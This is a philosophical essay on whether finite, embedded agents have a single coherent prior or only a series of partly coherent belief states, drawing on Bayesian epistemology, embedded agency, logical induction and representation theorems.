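# Do realistic agents have a prior, or only a series of partly coherent belief states?

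## What does it mean for an agent to have a prior?

A prior is the probability distribution an agent starts with and revises as evidence comes in. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Bayesian epistemology, whose core ideas go back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, studies how strongly an agent should believe things and how evidence should change that. In its standard picture, an agent begins with one prior and from then on only updates it. Much of decision theory assumes the same picture.

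Real agents fit this model badly because they are finite, make mistakes in logic and arithmetic, and live inside the world they are trying to understand. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore describe them as having a series of belief states, each of which only partly obeys the laws of probability, with no single starting distribution behind the series. Whether that description is right depends a good deal on what "having a prior" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

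### Credences, updating and choice

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. An agent's credences at one time make up its belief state. For example, an agent might consider two propositions one morning: A, that it will rain in the afternoon, and B, that the barometer fell overnight. The agent divides its confidence among the four possible combinations of true and false.

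| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| A and B (rain, barometer fell) | 30% |
| B without A (no rain, barometer fell) | 20% |
| A without B (rain, barometer steady) | 20% |
| Neither (no rain, barometer steady) | 30% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives roughly these three axioms of probability: no credence is negative, the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. By the third axiom, the agent's credence in rain is 30% plus 20%, or 50%, and its credence in a falling barometer is also 50%. A belief state that obeys the axioms is coherent. An agent that kept the four figures in the table but put its credence in rain at 55% would be incoherent. Coherence is more demanding than it looks, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and so must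 have credence 1, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

The table also fixes conditional credences, that is, credences on the supposition that something else is true. The credence in A given B is the share of B's credence that falls on A:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Conditionalization turns this ratio into a rule for changing one's mind. When an agent learns B and nothing more, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given B. If it learns that the barometer fell, it sets the two steady-barometer possibilities to zero, which leaves 30% for rain and 20% for no rain, and doubles both so that they sum to 100%. Its credence in rain rises from 50% to 60%. Had the barometer been steady, its credence in rain would have fallen to 40%. The rescaling preserves ratios, so rain remains one and a half times as probable as no rain among the possibilities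 where the barometer fell. Because rescaling is multiplication, a possibility that starts at zero stays there whatever the agent learns.

Credences guide action through expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella has utility 10, getting soaked has 0, and carrying an umbrella has 4.5 in any weather. At 50% confidence in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 5, which is higher than the 4.5 for taking it. After the agent learns that the barometer fell, its confidence in rain rises to 60%. Leaving the umbrella at home then has expected utility 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better.

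The agent can also judge whole plans before it looks at the barometer. The plan "take the umbrella if the barometer fell, otherwise leave it" has expected utility 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.25, more than always leaving it (5) or always taking it (4.5). The agent will still want to follow this plan once it has looked. Much of the appeal of a prior lies in this agreement between the plan and the later choice. The agreement depends on the agent's later credences being the ones the table fixed in advance.

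### The Dutch book

The most famous argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is about betting. Assume that an agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true. If the agent has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain, it will pay 60 cents for a bet on each, or $1.20 in all. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Each bet looks fair to the agent on its own, since a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents balances a 0.4 chance of losing 60, but together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

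The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if an agent's betting prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side, and if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets does. It is less clear how much this proves about rationality, since an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker and can decline to bet if it does. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that incoherent prices can guarantee a gain. The agent above would sell both bets for $1.20 and pay out only $1, so by the same logic one could argue that everybody ought to be incoherent.

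Hájek avoids this problem by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent agents can then have sure gains too, for example by buying the two bets at 45 cents each, but only incoherent agents are exposed to sure losses. Other defenders put less weight on the money. Two bets that together always return $1 are worth $1, so an agent whose credences price them at $1.20 in total has valued the same thing in two ways. On this reading, the loss is a symptom of the agent's real fault, which is inconsistency. That seems the better reading, though it leaves open how serious the fault is in an agent that cannot check all its credences against one another.

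### Bounded agents and embedded agents

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. As a result, it can be bad at arithmetic, and it may never have thought of some relevant possibility, like a player who discovers a rule of a board game halfway through. Until the agent thinks of that possibility, its belief state contains no credence for it, not even a low one. Macé, Clifton and Kollin build their account of commitment in *Open-minded updatelessness* around this case.

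An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to influence, so her own decision is one more fact about that world. Her mind is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so it can change, break or improve, and it is too small to contain an accurate and detailed model of its surroundings.

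A prior makes sense for Alexei because he can list the possible games, give each a credence, and rule out those that do not match what appears on the screen. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter formalized such an agent as AIXI. It gives some initial credence to every computable environment, with more for those generated by shorter programs, and then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about her world, so Demski and Garrabrant infer that she will have to make updates that do not fit the Bayesian framework.

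Emmy can easily hold the four-row table about rain and barometers, but she cannot hold a distribution over complete descriptions of the world that contains her. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* considers an agent that stores a diagram of causes and effects instead of a list of every possible state. If each thing in the world has few direct causes, the diagram grows in proportion to the size of the world, while the list grows exponentially. But the diagram is still too big for an agent inside that world to store.

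Being bounded and being embedded are different limitations. A chess program on a slow computer is bounded, but it is outside the game it plays, as Alexei is. Much theory still assumes an agent in his position. For example, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards without building a model of its surroundings, treats the agent as separate from its environment.

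### Three claims in one phrase

The word "prior" has a weak use that settles nothing. Statisticians and philosophers often call an agent's credences before some new piece of evidence its prior, so that Tuesday's credences are the prior for Wednesday's news. Anyone with credences has priors of that sort. The dispute is about a single coherent distribution from which all the later credences follow. To say that an agent has one of those may be to make any of three claims:

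- **Storage:** the agent holds the distribution somewhere, in memory or in a brain, and computes its later credences from it.
- **Description:** the agent's successive belief states match those that some prior would have produced, whatever goes on inside the agent.
- **Norm:** the agent ought to reason as if from one prior, whether or not it does.

A simple device can satisfy the description claim and fail the storage claim. Suppose it contains no table, only three numbers: it reports 50% for rain, then changes to 60% if the barometer fell or 40% if it was steady. The device has no credence about the barometer, but an observer can work out that only a 50% credence in B fits these numbers, because 50% is halfway between 40% and 60%. The observer can then rebuild all four rows of the table, so the device behaves as if it had one. If the device instead went to 60% after a fall and 55% after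 a steady reading, no table for A and B would fit, because the starting figure of 50% is below both possible later figures. The description claim therefore rules some devices out, at least as long as the observer may not add further propositions to the table.

Theorists who ascribe beliefs to a system from outside often work in this as-if way. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) discusses one such proposal, which adds the condition that the interpretation must stay consistent over time. Without this condition, an observer could ascribe a new prior to the agent every day. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually state it, does not require the agent to store a prior either. It requires only that credences change *as if* the agent had set its credence in the possibilities ruled out by the evidence to zero and rescaled the rest, so any procedure with the same result will do. Even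 the ur-prior, the distribution that represents an agent's views before it had any evidence, need not be a state the agent was ever in. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* introduces it as a function that *models* those initial degrees of belief.

One can also hold the norm claim while rejecting the other two. Many Bayesians agree that humans are incoherent and could not be otherwise. This invites the objection that nobody ought to do the impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, some Bayesians reply by distinguishing two kinds of "ought". "There ought to be no war" describes an ideal without requiring anything of anyone in particular, and "Credences ought to be coherent" may be the same kind of statement. This reply protects the ideal but leaves open what Emmy should do with the incoherent credences she has.

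Storage without the norm is also possible. A program for Bayesian statistics stores a prior, and its user may have good reason to stop trusting that prior. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, no agent can put every possible truth into its prior at the start, and the standard conception leaves it no room to readjust when its initial assumptions begin to look faulty. Beddor gives the example of Ira, who is certain from the outset that the moon is made of green cheese. Ira's credences are coherent and he conditionalizes without error, so no evidence consistent with that certainty will ever reduce it, and it would be better if he abandoned his prior.

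### A series of semi-coherent belief states

On the rival view, a bounded and embedded agent plausibly has credences in only some propositions at any moment, and those credences fit together imperfectly. It might have a credence of 50% in B, 60% in A given B, and 28% in A and B together, although the first two imply 30% for the third. Such a belief state is semi-coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability only approximately, or only among some propositions. By tomorrow the agent may have fixed this discrepancy and acquired another. Its history is then a sequence of such states, which evidence, calculation, forgetting and new ideas help shape.

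The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a related position called radical probabilism. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, he rejected the ideas that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that an agent may change its beliefs only by becoming certain of something. He called the opposing doctrine "dogmatic probabilism", which *Radical Probabilism* defines as the view that a Bayesian update should explain any rational change in belief. Jeffrey's agents can still be coherent at each moment, so his view gives up less than the view that agents have only a series of partly coherent belief states.

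The difference affects how we judge an agent whose update departs from its table. Suppose the agent learns that the barometer fell (B) and ends up at 65% for rain. If its prior was the table, then either it learned something besides B or it made a mistake. If the table was only this morning's rough attempt, 65% may be the better-considered figure. The usual arguments for conditionalization rule this out less firmly than one might expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them support the rule that an agent with a plan for responding to B should plan to conditionalize on it. Whether the agent must carry out that plan when it learns B is a further question. Still, a view that lets agents overrule their earlier credences needs some other way to tell improvements from arbitrary changes.

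Having a single prior matters more when an agent plans in advance. The umbrella plan worked because the agent that made it and the agent that carried it out used the same table. Macé and colleagues describe a game of Chicken in which Alice commits to driving straight, confident that her opponent will predict this and swerve. It has not occurred to her that an opponent might drive straight no matter what she does. Once she thinks of this possibility, she cannot conditionalize on it, because her old distribution has no entry for such an opponent. She has to form a new distribution and then decide whether the old commitment still binds her. Updateless choice, which is acting on the policy that an earlier belief state judged best, would hold her to a plan she made before she had thought of the danger.

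## Can a finite agent hold a coherent probability distribution?

Alice would have avoided her mistake if her first distribution had covered every kind of opponent she might meet. A finite agent that wants such a complete distribution faces four obstacles: the space needed to store it, the time needed to use it, the requirement that the agent be certain of every theorem, and a world bigger than the agent. Clever representation removes most of the storage problem, but nothing removes the problem of being certain of every theorem for an agent that has credences about all of arithmetic.

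### Storage

The table for rain and the barometer has four rows, and because the credences must sum to 1, any three determine the fourth. Each further yes-or-no proposition doubles the number of rows, so an unrestricted distribution over n propositions takes 2^n − 1 numbers. For 300 propositions that is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. Most people have opinions on far more than 300 things.

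This count assumes that each row can have any credence. An agent that treats 300 coin tosses as independent needs only one number per coin. The diagrams of causes and effects described earlier, known as Bayesian networks or belief networks, also reduce the count, but without assuming full independence. Such a network has a node for each proposition and arrows showing which propositions bear directly on which others. Each node stores only its credences given the nodes that point to it. If no node has more than three incoming arrows, each node needs at most 2^3 = 8 numbers, and 300 propositions need at most 2,400. The agent can compute the credence of any of the 2^300 rows by multiplying 300 numbers.

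An agent with a compact model of this sort does have a real prior, since the 2,400 numbers fix one coherent distribution over all 300 propositions. But the agent can represent only a tiny fraction of possible priors, because a memory of b bits has at most 2^b states and so can represent at most 2^b distributions.

*How We Picture Bayesian Agents* suggests that an embedded agent could build its model of the whole world from reusable parts. A program for computing factorials can call itself on the next smaller number, so a few lines of code can represent an infinitely long diagram of causes and effects. An agent could likewise store one model of how trees grow and use it for every tree. It could then represent a world bigger than its own memory, if that world has enough repeated structure. The position of every leaf probably can't be compressed this way, so the agent's prior would have to describe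 forests and trees and omit most of the leaves.

### Computation

An agent that has stored a network still has to compute its credences from it. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

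Computing a coherent credence can be at least as hard as working out whether a logical formula can be true. Consider a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that contains 300 yes-or-no variables. A network can represent it with a fair coin for each variable and a node for each part of the formula, ending with a node for the whole formula. The network is only about as long as the formula, but the credence in its last node equals the share of the 2^300 possible settings of the variables that make the formula true. That share is above zero exactly when at least one setting makes the formula true, so anyone who could always compute the credence quickly could also quickly tell whether any such formula can be true.

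Cooper's result concerns the worst case, in networks of any shape and with evidence about any of the nodes. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some classes of network have algorithms that take less than exponential time. Networks in which at most one path connects any two nodes are a standard example. But according to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, finding the most probable overall explanation of the evidence is NP-hard even when the network's size grows only in proportion to the number of variables, and even under various restrictions on the network's shape.

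Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that computing even approximate credences is NP-hard, for any fixed error below 0.5 that the agent will accept. This standard is very low, because an agent that always answers "50%" is never off by more than 0.5. The difficulty comes from improbable evidence. In a network built around a logic puzzle, the evidence can be so rare that the credence in some proposition, given that evidence, is close to 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it has none. Even a crude estimate of that credence would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

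Approximation is still feasible when the evidence is less unusual. The agent can simulate the network many times, keep the runs that match what it has observed, and count how often the proposition is true in them. With 10,000 matching runs, the typical error is at most half a percentage point. Collecting that many takes about ten million simulations if the evidence had a probability of one in a thousand, which a computer can manage, but far too many to run if the probability was one in 2^300.

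A hardness result of this kind shows that the credences an agent acts on may differ from those its prior implies. The agent may still have a prior, because the network may be stored in its memory. If the network is stored but the credences differ, then of the three claims about priors, the one about storage is true and the one about description is false.

The compact-model reply accepts some of this. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, an update starts at the nodes the agent has observed and spreads outward until the changes become negligible. Most updates should stop early, since a bird flying past the office window, for example, gives the agent no information about the price of gasoline. Which algorithm would do this in a large model remains an open problem. The agent may also save old results and fail to update them. Suppose it has decided that a picnic will take place exactly if it does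 not rain, and has saved a credence of 50% in the picnic. It learns that the barometer fell and raises its credence in rain to 60%, but the saved figure stays at 50% instead of falling to 40%, so its belief state is now incoherent. In practice, the agent has a coherent distribution in memory and a semi-coherent belief state that follows the distribution as far as time allows. That is close to having a prior, and how close depends on how much of the model the agent has worked through.

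### Logic

Logical omniscience covers mathematics too. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a digit of pi. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, and suppose D is true.

1. The rules of arithmetic settle the digit, so there is no possibility in which 1 + 1 = 2 and D is false.
2. If B is true in every possibility where A is true, then the sum that gives the credence in B includes everything in the sum for A. The credence in B is therefore at least as high as the credence in A.
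3. The credence in D is therefore at least as high as the credence in 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1.

If the digit is not a 7, the same steps show that the credence in D must be 0. Yet an agent that has not done the calculation would sensibly give D a credence of about 10%. Such an agent is open to a Dutch book, because someone who has worked out that the digit is a 7 can buy a $1 bet on D from the agent for 10 cents and make 90 cents in every possible case. The same requirement applies to the output of every program that eventually stops, because a list of the program's steps proves what it outputs (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016, *Inductive Coherence*), so a coherent agent would know the prime factors of every number.

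No program can assign coherent credences to all the sentences of a sufficiently rich theory, even if it can think about each sentence for as long as it needs. This is true even though an agent with enough time could prove any particular theorem. A theory is sufficiently rich if it is consistent, a program can list its axioms, and it contains enough arithmetic to describe how programs run. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, meets these conditions (assuming, as nearly all mathematicians do, that it is consistent). To be coherent over the theory, an agent must give credence 1 to each theorem. When the theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the agent's credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of its credences in the two sentences.

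Demski and Garrabrant trace the result to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In the form needed here, the theorem says that no program can go through all the sentences of such a theory and accept either each sentence or its negation, while accepting every theorem and never contradicting itself. A program for coherent credences would make this possible:

1. Suppose a program can compute coherent credences to any desired precision.
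2. Take the sentences one at a time and keep a list of those accepted so far, making sure that the credence in the whole list being true stays above zero.
3. For the next sentence S, consider the credence in the list together with S and the credence in the list together with not-S. These add up to the credence in the list, so at least one of them is above zero.
4. Compute both more and more precisely until one of them is clearly above zero, and accept S or not-S accordingly.
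5. The negation of a theorem has credence zero, and so does a contradiction, so this procedure never accepts either. It therefore does what Gödel's theorem says no program can do.

More memory or a faster processor makes no difference to this argument, so it bears on what agents ought to do as well as what they can do. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that if no computable agent can satisfy a norm, the norm does not bind real agents. A defender can still call coherence over arithmetic an ideal, but even a computer with unlimited time could not reach it.

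#### Restricted domains

The proof applies only to a program that has a credence for every sentence of the theory, so it does not apply to the rain table. Lopez-Wild observes that most of the probability distributions statisticians and philosophers use in practice are computable. An agent that keeps to a domain with a computable distribution can have a true prior for it.

It is harder to find a domain that is both safe and wide enough for science. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's requirements that the language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which are often mathematical, and that the probabilities should be accessible to a reasoner. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed judging a prior by its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white". Mercier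 and colleagues object that this gives up the mathematics, which was the reason for using a rich language. One could instead keep part of arithmetic, but the computable priors they find this way cover only statements in which every "for all" has an upper limit. Such a prior could assign a credence to the claim that every even number from 4 to one million is the sum of two primes, but not to Goldbach's conjecture, which extends this claim to every even number above 2.

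People revise their opinions about open conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues write in *Logical Induction* that Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A restricted prior cannot explain such a revision.

#### Getting closer and closer

Perhaps the agent could approach a coherent distribution without ever reaching it. Mercier and colleagues show that some coherent distributions over Peano arithmetic are computable in the limit, meaning a program can produce an endless series of estimates that converge on the distribution's credences. To construct one, they start with all the theorems, go through every other sentence in order, and add each one unless the sentences already in the collection refute it, in which case they add its negation. Sentences in the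 finished collection get credence 1 and the rest get 0. A weighted average of several such distributions gives credences in between, which evidence can change.

The agent can never tell how far an estimate is from its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast those methods converge. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings, a prior of this kind is as useless as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic at all. That may be too harsh, since some of the estimates could be good. But an agent that runs such a program never reaches the prior. It has only its current estimate at each moment, so over its life it has a series of partly coherent belief states.

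Even this kind of convergence fails if the final credences have to generalize from examples in a natural way. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim about every even number, and an agent can check any single case. If the conjecture is true, it seems reasonable that the agent's credence in it should approach 1 as it checks more cases. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied programs that behave this way for every true claim of that form. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), they proved that if the limiting credences also satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, the program must give arbitrarily low credence to some true claims of the form "for every number there is another number such that...", which is one step more complex. The twin prime conjecture has this form.

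*Logical Induction* states the same result as a conflict between requirements. An ideal belief state has no computable approximation if it meets all three of these:

- It becomes certain of a true universal claim once it has taken in all the instances.
- It is never certain about a claim that lacks a proof or a disproof.
- It is coherent in a weak sense.

Logical induction, the authors' own method of assigning credences to unproved claims, gives up the first requirement.

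A stronger version of that requirement, the Gaifman condition, requires the credence in any universal claim to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that its first n instances are all true, however complex those instances are. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic that meets this condition must give credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define that distribution, so no program can even converge on it.

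#### Updating on theorems

An agent can also approximate a coherent distribution by starting with a computable one that is not fully coherent and conditionalizing on each theorem it proves. Suppose the four rows of the rain table concerned two unproved mathematical claims, A and B, each with a credence of 50%. If the agent then proves that A implies B, it eliminates the 20% row in which A is true and B is false, and rescales the remaining 80% to total 100%. Its credence in A falls to 30/80, or 37.5%, and its credence in B rises to 50/80, or 62.5%.

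*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how this small effect becomes a serious problem. Someone can lower the agent's credence in a claim by continuing to show the agent further things that the claim implies, or raise the credence by showing the agent things that imply the claim. They can push the credence up or down at will, even though all the theorems they show are true. Demski and Garrabrant connect this instability to the fact that no hypothesis in a computable prior is correct about all of mathematics.

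*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's solution. His prior comes from drawing sentences at random and rejecting any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. The check ignores what "every" and "some" mean, so a program can carry it out. With a suitable form of Bayesian updating, nobody can manipulate these credences indefinitely, and they converge to a coherent distribution. Of the replies to the logical obstacle, this comes closest to saving a prior for all of mathematics. The agent starts from one distribution and updates it, but that initial distribution is coherent only by the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

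### Size

Realizability is the assumption that the prior gives positive probability to the true world. An agent can have a perfectly coherent prior without it. For example, a prior over a coin's bias can be coherent even if it rules out the coin's true bias.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent gives 50% credence to the hypothesis that it lands heads one third of the time and 50% to the hypothesis that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head is twice as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, so it doubles the odds in favour of the second, and each tail halves them. After any number of tosses, those odds are 2 to the power (heads minus tails).

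| Heads minus tails | Odds for "two thirds" | Credence in "two thirds" |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| +3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| −3 | 1 to 8 | 11.1% |
| −10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |

With a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and tails keeps returning to zero, but it also eventually exceeds any given limit in either direction, so the agent's credences never settle. Yet most of the time the agent is confident in one of two false hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, for example, there is about a 90% chance that heads and tails differ by at least ten, which would make the agent at least 99.9% confident in one of them.

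The agent's one remaining guarantee is that it can never do much worse than the better of its two hypotheses. It gave each a credence of one half at the start, so the probability it assigned to the whole sequence of tosses is always at least half of what either hypothesis assigned. But here both hypotheses are poor. Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, an agent's credences may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily far off, and it may misidentify causes.

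The agent's credences swing endlessly only if the coin's bias is exactly halfway between the hypotheses. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the agent would eventually settle on "two thirds" and stay there, even though that hypothesis is false. The problem is also easy to fix for a coin, because an agent that gives any positive credence to "fair" at the start will become confident of it if the coin is fair. "Good enough" approximation often works in practice for a similar reason, since a prior with many closely spaced hypotheses will usually contain one near the truth.

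It is less clear that an agent can do the same for the whole world. Being smaller than the world does not rule it out, because the world might have a short description. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out only a few of their consequences. The true hypothesis would then be in the prior, but the agent would not know how much to raise or lower its probability after an observation.

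Other agents make realizability harder to achieve. Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and each predicts the other's move with certainty and plays the move that beats it. The predictions can't both be right, because then both players would win. So at least one of them has a prior that rules out what the other does. Now suppose Bob is a larger agent who can run a copy of Ann's program to find out her move and beat it. A correct hypothesis about Bob has to include that copy of Ann, which is also considering hypotheses about Bob. If Ann runs this hypothesis to predict his move, the calculation never ends.

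Game theory avoids the contradiction by having each player choose every move with probability one third. Neither can then gain by changing strategy, and each can hold a true belief about the other. But the theory assumes this belief and does not explain how agents that start out uncertain about one another could learn it. To learn it, each agent needs a prior with a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the other's actual strategy.

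Reflective oracles provide such priors in theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle, and it answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues use this construction for agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so the agents predict their own actions too. Their prior includes every computable universe and favours the simpler ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior has a grain of truth, so the agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

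This is a real prior, so being part of the world does not in itself prevent an agent from having one. But the proof requires an oracle that nobody can build and agents with unlimited computing power who know all the consequences of their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues call these agents idealized and suggest that they might serve as a standard for agents that learn among other agents. A finite agent could only approximate that standard, and would still face the limits on computation and logic that the oracle removes.

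## Can any series of belief states be redescribed as one prior being updated?

The description claim requires only that an agent's belief states match a prior, so an agent that cannot store a prior might still satisfy it. An observer could look for a matching prior by inferring the agent's credences from its choices at one time, or by following its credences as they change. Either way, a match is easier to find than one might expect, which makes the description claim easier to satisfy but less informative.

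### Credences from choices

In 1926 Frank Ramsey described a way to work out an agent's credences from its preferences. He began with a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. If the agent does not mind whether a prize depends on heads or on tails, its credence in heads must be one half. Ramsey then used gambles on that coin to build a scale of utilities. For example, if the agent is indifferent between a sure outcome and a coin toss for two others, the utility of the sure outcome is halfway between the utilities of the other two.

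Once he had the utilities, Ramsey could find the credence in any proposition E. He looked for three outcomes such that the agent is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and getting the best if E is true and the worst if E is false. Then:

P(E) = (u(middle) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

In the umbrella example, a dry walk without an umbrella has utility 10, carrying the umbrella has 4.5 and getting soaked has 0. If the agent is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it at home, its credence in a dry afternoon is 4.5/10, or 45%.

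This works only if the agent maximizes expected utility. Ramsey proposed axioms about preferences that guarantee it, and Leonard Savage gave a more general set in 1954. Savage's axioms require, among other things, that the agent can compare any two acts, that its preferences are never circular, and that its choice between two acts doesn't depend on the cases where both have the same result. He proved that an agent whose preferences meet all his axioms maximizes expected utility under exactly one probability function, paired with a utility function. Philosophers call results like this representation theorems.

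A fit of this kind does not show that the agent *has* those credences. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that another function fits the same preferences. It multiplies every credence by 9 and adds 1, so the scale runs from 1 to 10. At 50% confidence in rain, rain and no rain each get 5.5. These add up to 11, but a certainty gets only 10, so the new function breaks the laws of probability. If the agent subtracts 1 from each number before multiplying by the utilities, leaving the umbrella at home scores 10 × 4.5 + 0 × 4.5 = 45, and taking it scores 4.5 × 4.5 + 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5. Both scores are nine times the expected utilities, so the agent makes the same choices. Savage's probability function is unique only if we assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

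One can reply that Zynda has only changed the units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because both functions rank propositions in the same order of likelihood. This seems right about the ranking, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that the numbers, and the laws they obey, may belong to the observer's description and not to the agent.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk can still think that rain is more likely than snow, but none of the monk's preferences reflect this, so credences can't just be facts about preferences. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that defining credences through the theorems also leaves decision theory with no useful advice. If an agent's credences are whatever makes it an expected-utility maximizer, then any agent with credences already maximizes expected utility, and an agent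 that breaks the axioms has no credences to apply the advice to.

### Credences from partly irrational choices

Real people break the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais described a case in 1953. Some people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility u of winning nothing is zero, the second preference means 0.10 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million). Adding 0.89 × u($1 million) to both sides makes the first gamble better than the certain million, which contradicts the first preference.

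Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, argues that such people still have credences, since they presumably use them to compare the gambles. To find those credences, he uses only the simplest bets, which pay a prize if some proposition is true and a worse outcome otherwise. If Ann would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. The bets must meet a few conditions:

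- Ann can compare any two bets for the same prize, and her preferences among them never run in a circle.
- Changing the prize does not change which proposition she would rather bet on.
- She never prefers a bet on a prize to the prize itself, or the worse outcome to the bet.
- If she would rather bet on drawing a red marble than a black one, she would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", and vice versa.

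A further technical condition is that Ann can divide possibilities as finely as she likes, for instance by imagining more and more coin tosses. Suppose she regards the 1,024 possible results of ten tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on 307 of those results, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 30%. More tosses narrow the range, and in the limit only one number remains. Neth proves that these conditions determine exactly one probability function for Ann. The method works even if she makes the Allais choices and can't compare most of her options. Decision theorists can then use her credences to advise her about harder choices.

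This improves on Ramsey and Savage, but it recovers coherent credences from irrational *preferences*, not from incoherent *beliefs*. Neth shows that if Ann breaks one of the four listed conditions, no probability function matches her judgements of which events are more likely. She would break the last one if she preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, but preferred a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Daniel Ellsberg described such preferences in 1961.

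The technical condition is also a problem for finite agents, because it requires infinitely many possibilities. Without it, the other conditions do not guarantee that any probability function matches the agent's comparisons. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of events by likelihood that meets the ordinary requirements but matches no probability function. Neth is content to treat Ann's comparisons as psychologically real and the numbers as a device for talking about them. On that view, an observer may be unable to assign a finite agent a unique distribution even when its comparisons are coherent.

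### Conditioning on an added event

Now suppose the observer already knows the agent's credences and wants to explain how they change. The agent glances at a murky sky, and its credence in rain goes from 50% to 80%. It has no credence in any proposition that captures what it saw, which Jeffrey's theory of belief change allows for. The observer can still treat the change as conditionalization by adding an event, E, to the agent's table.

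| | E | Not E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| No rain | 10% | 40% | 50% |

E has a probability of 80% given rain and 20% given no rain. Its total probability is 50%, and rain accounts for 40 of those 50 points, so conditioning on E raises the credence in rain to 80%.

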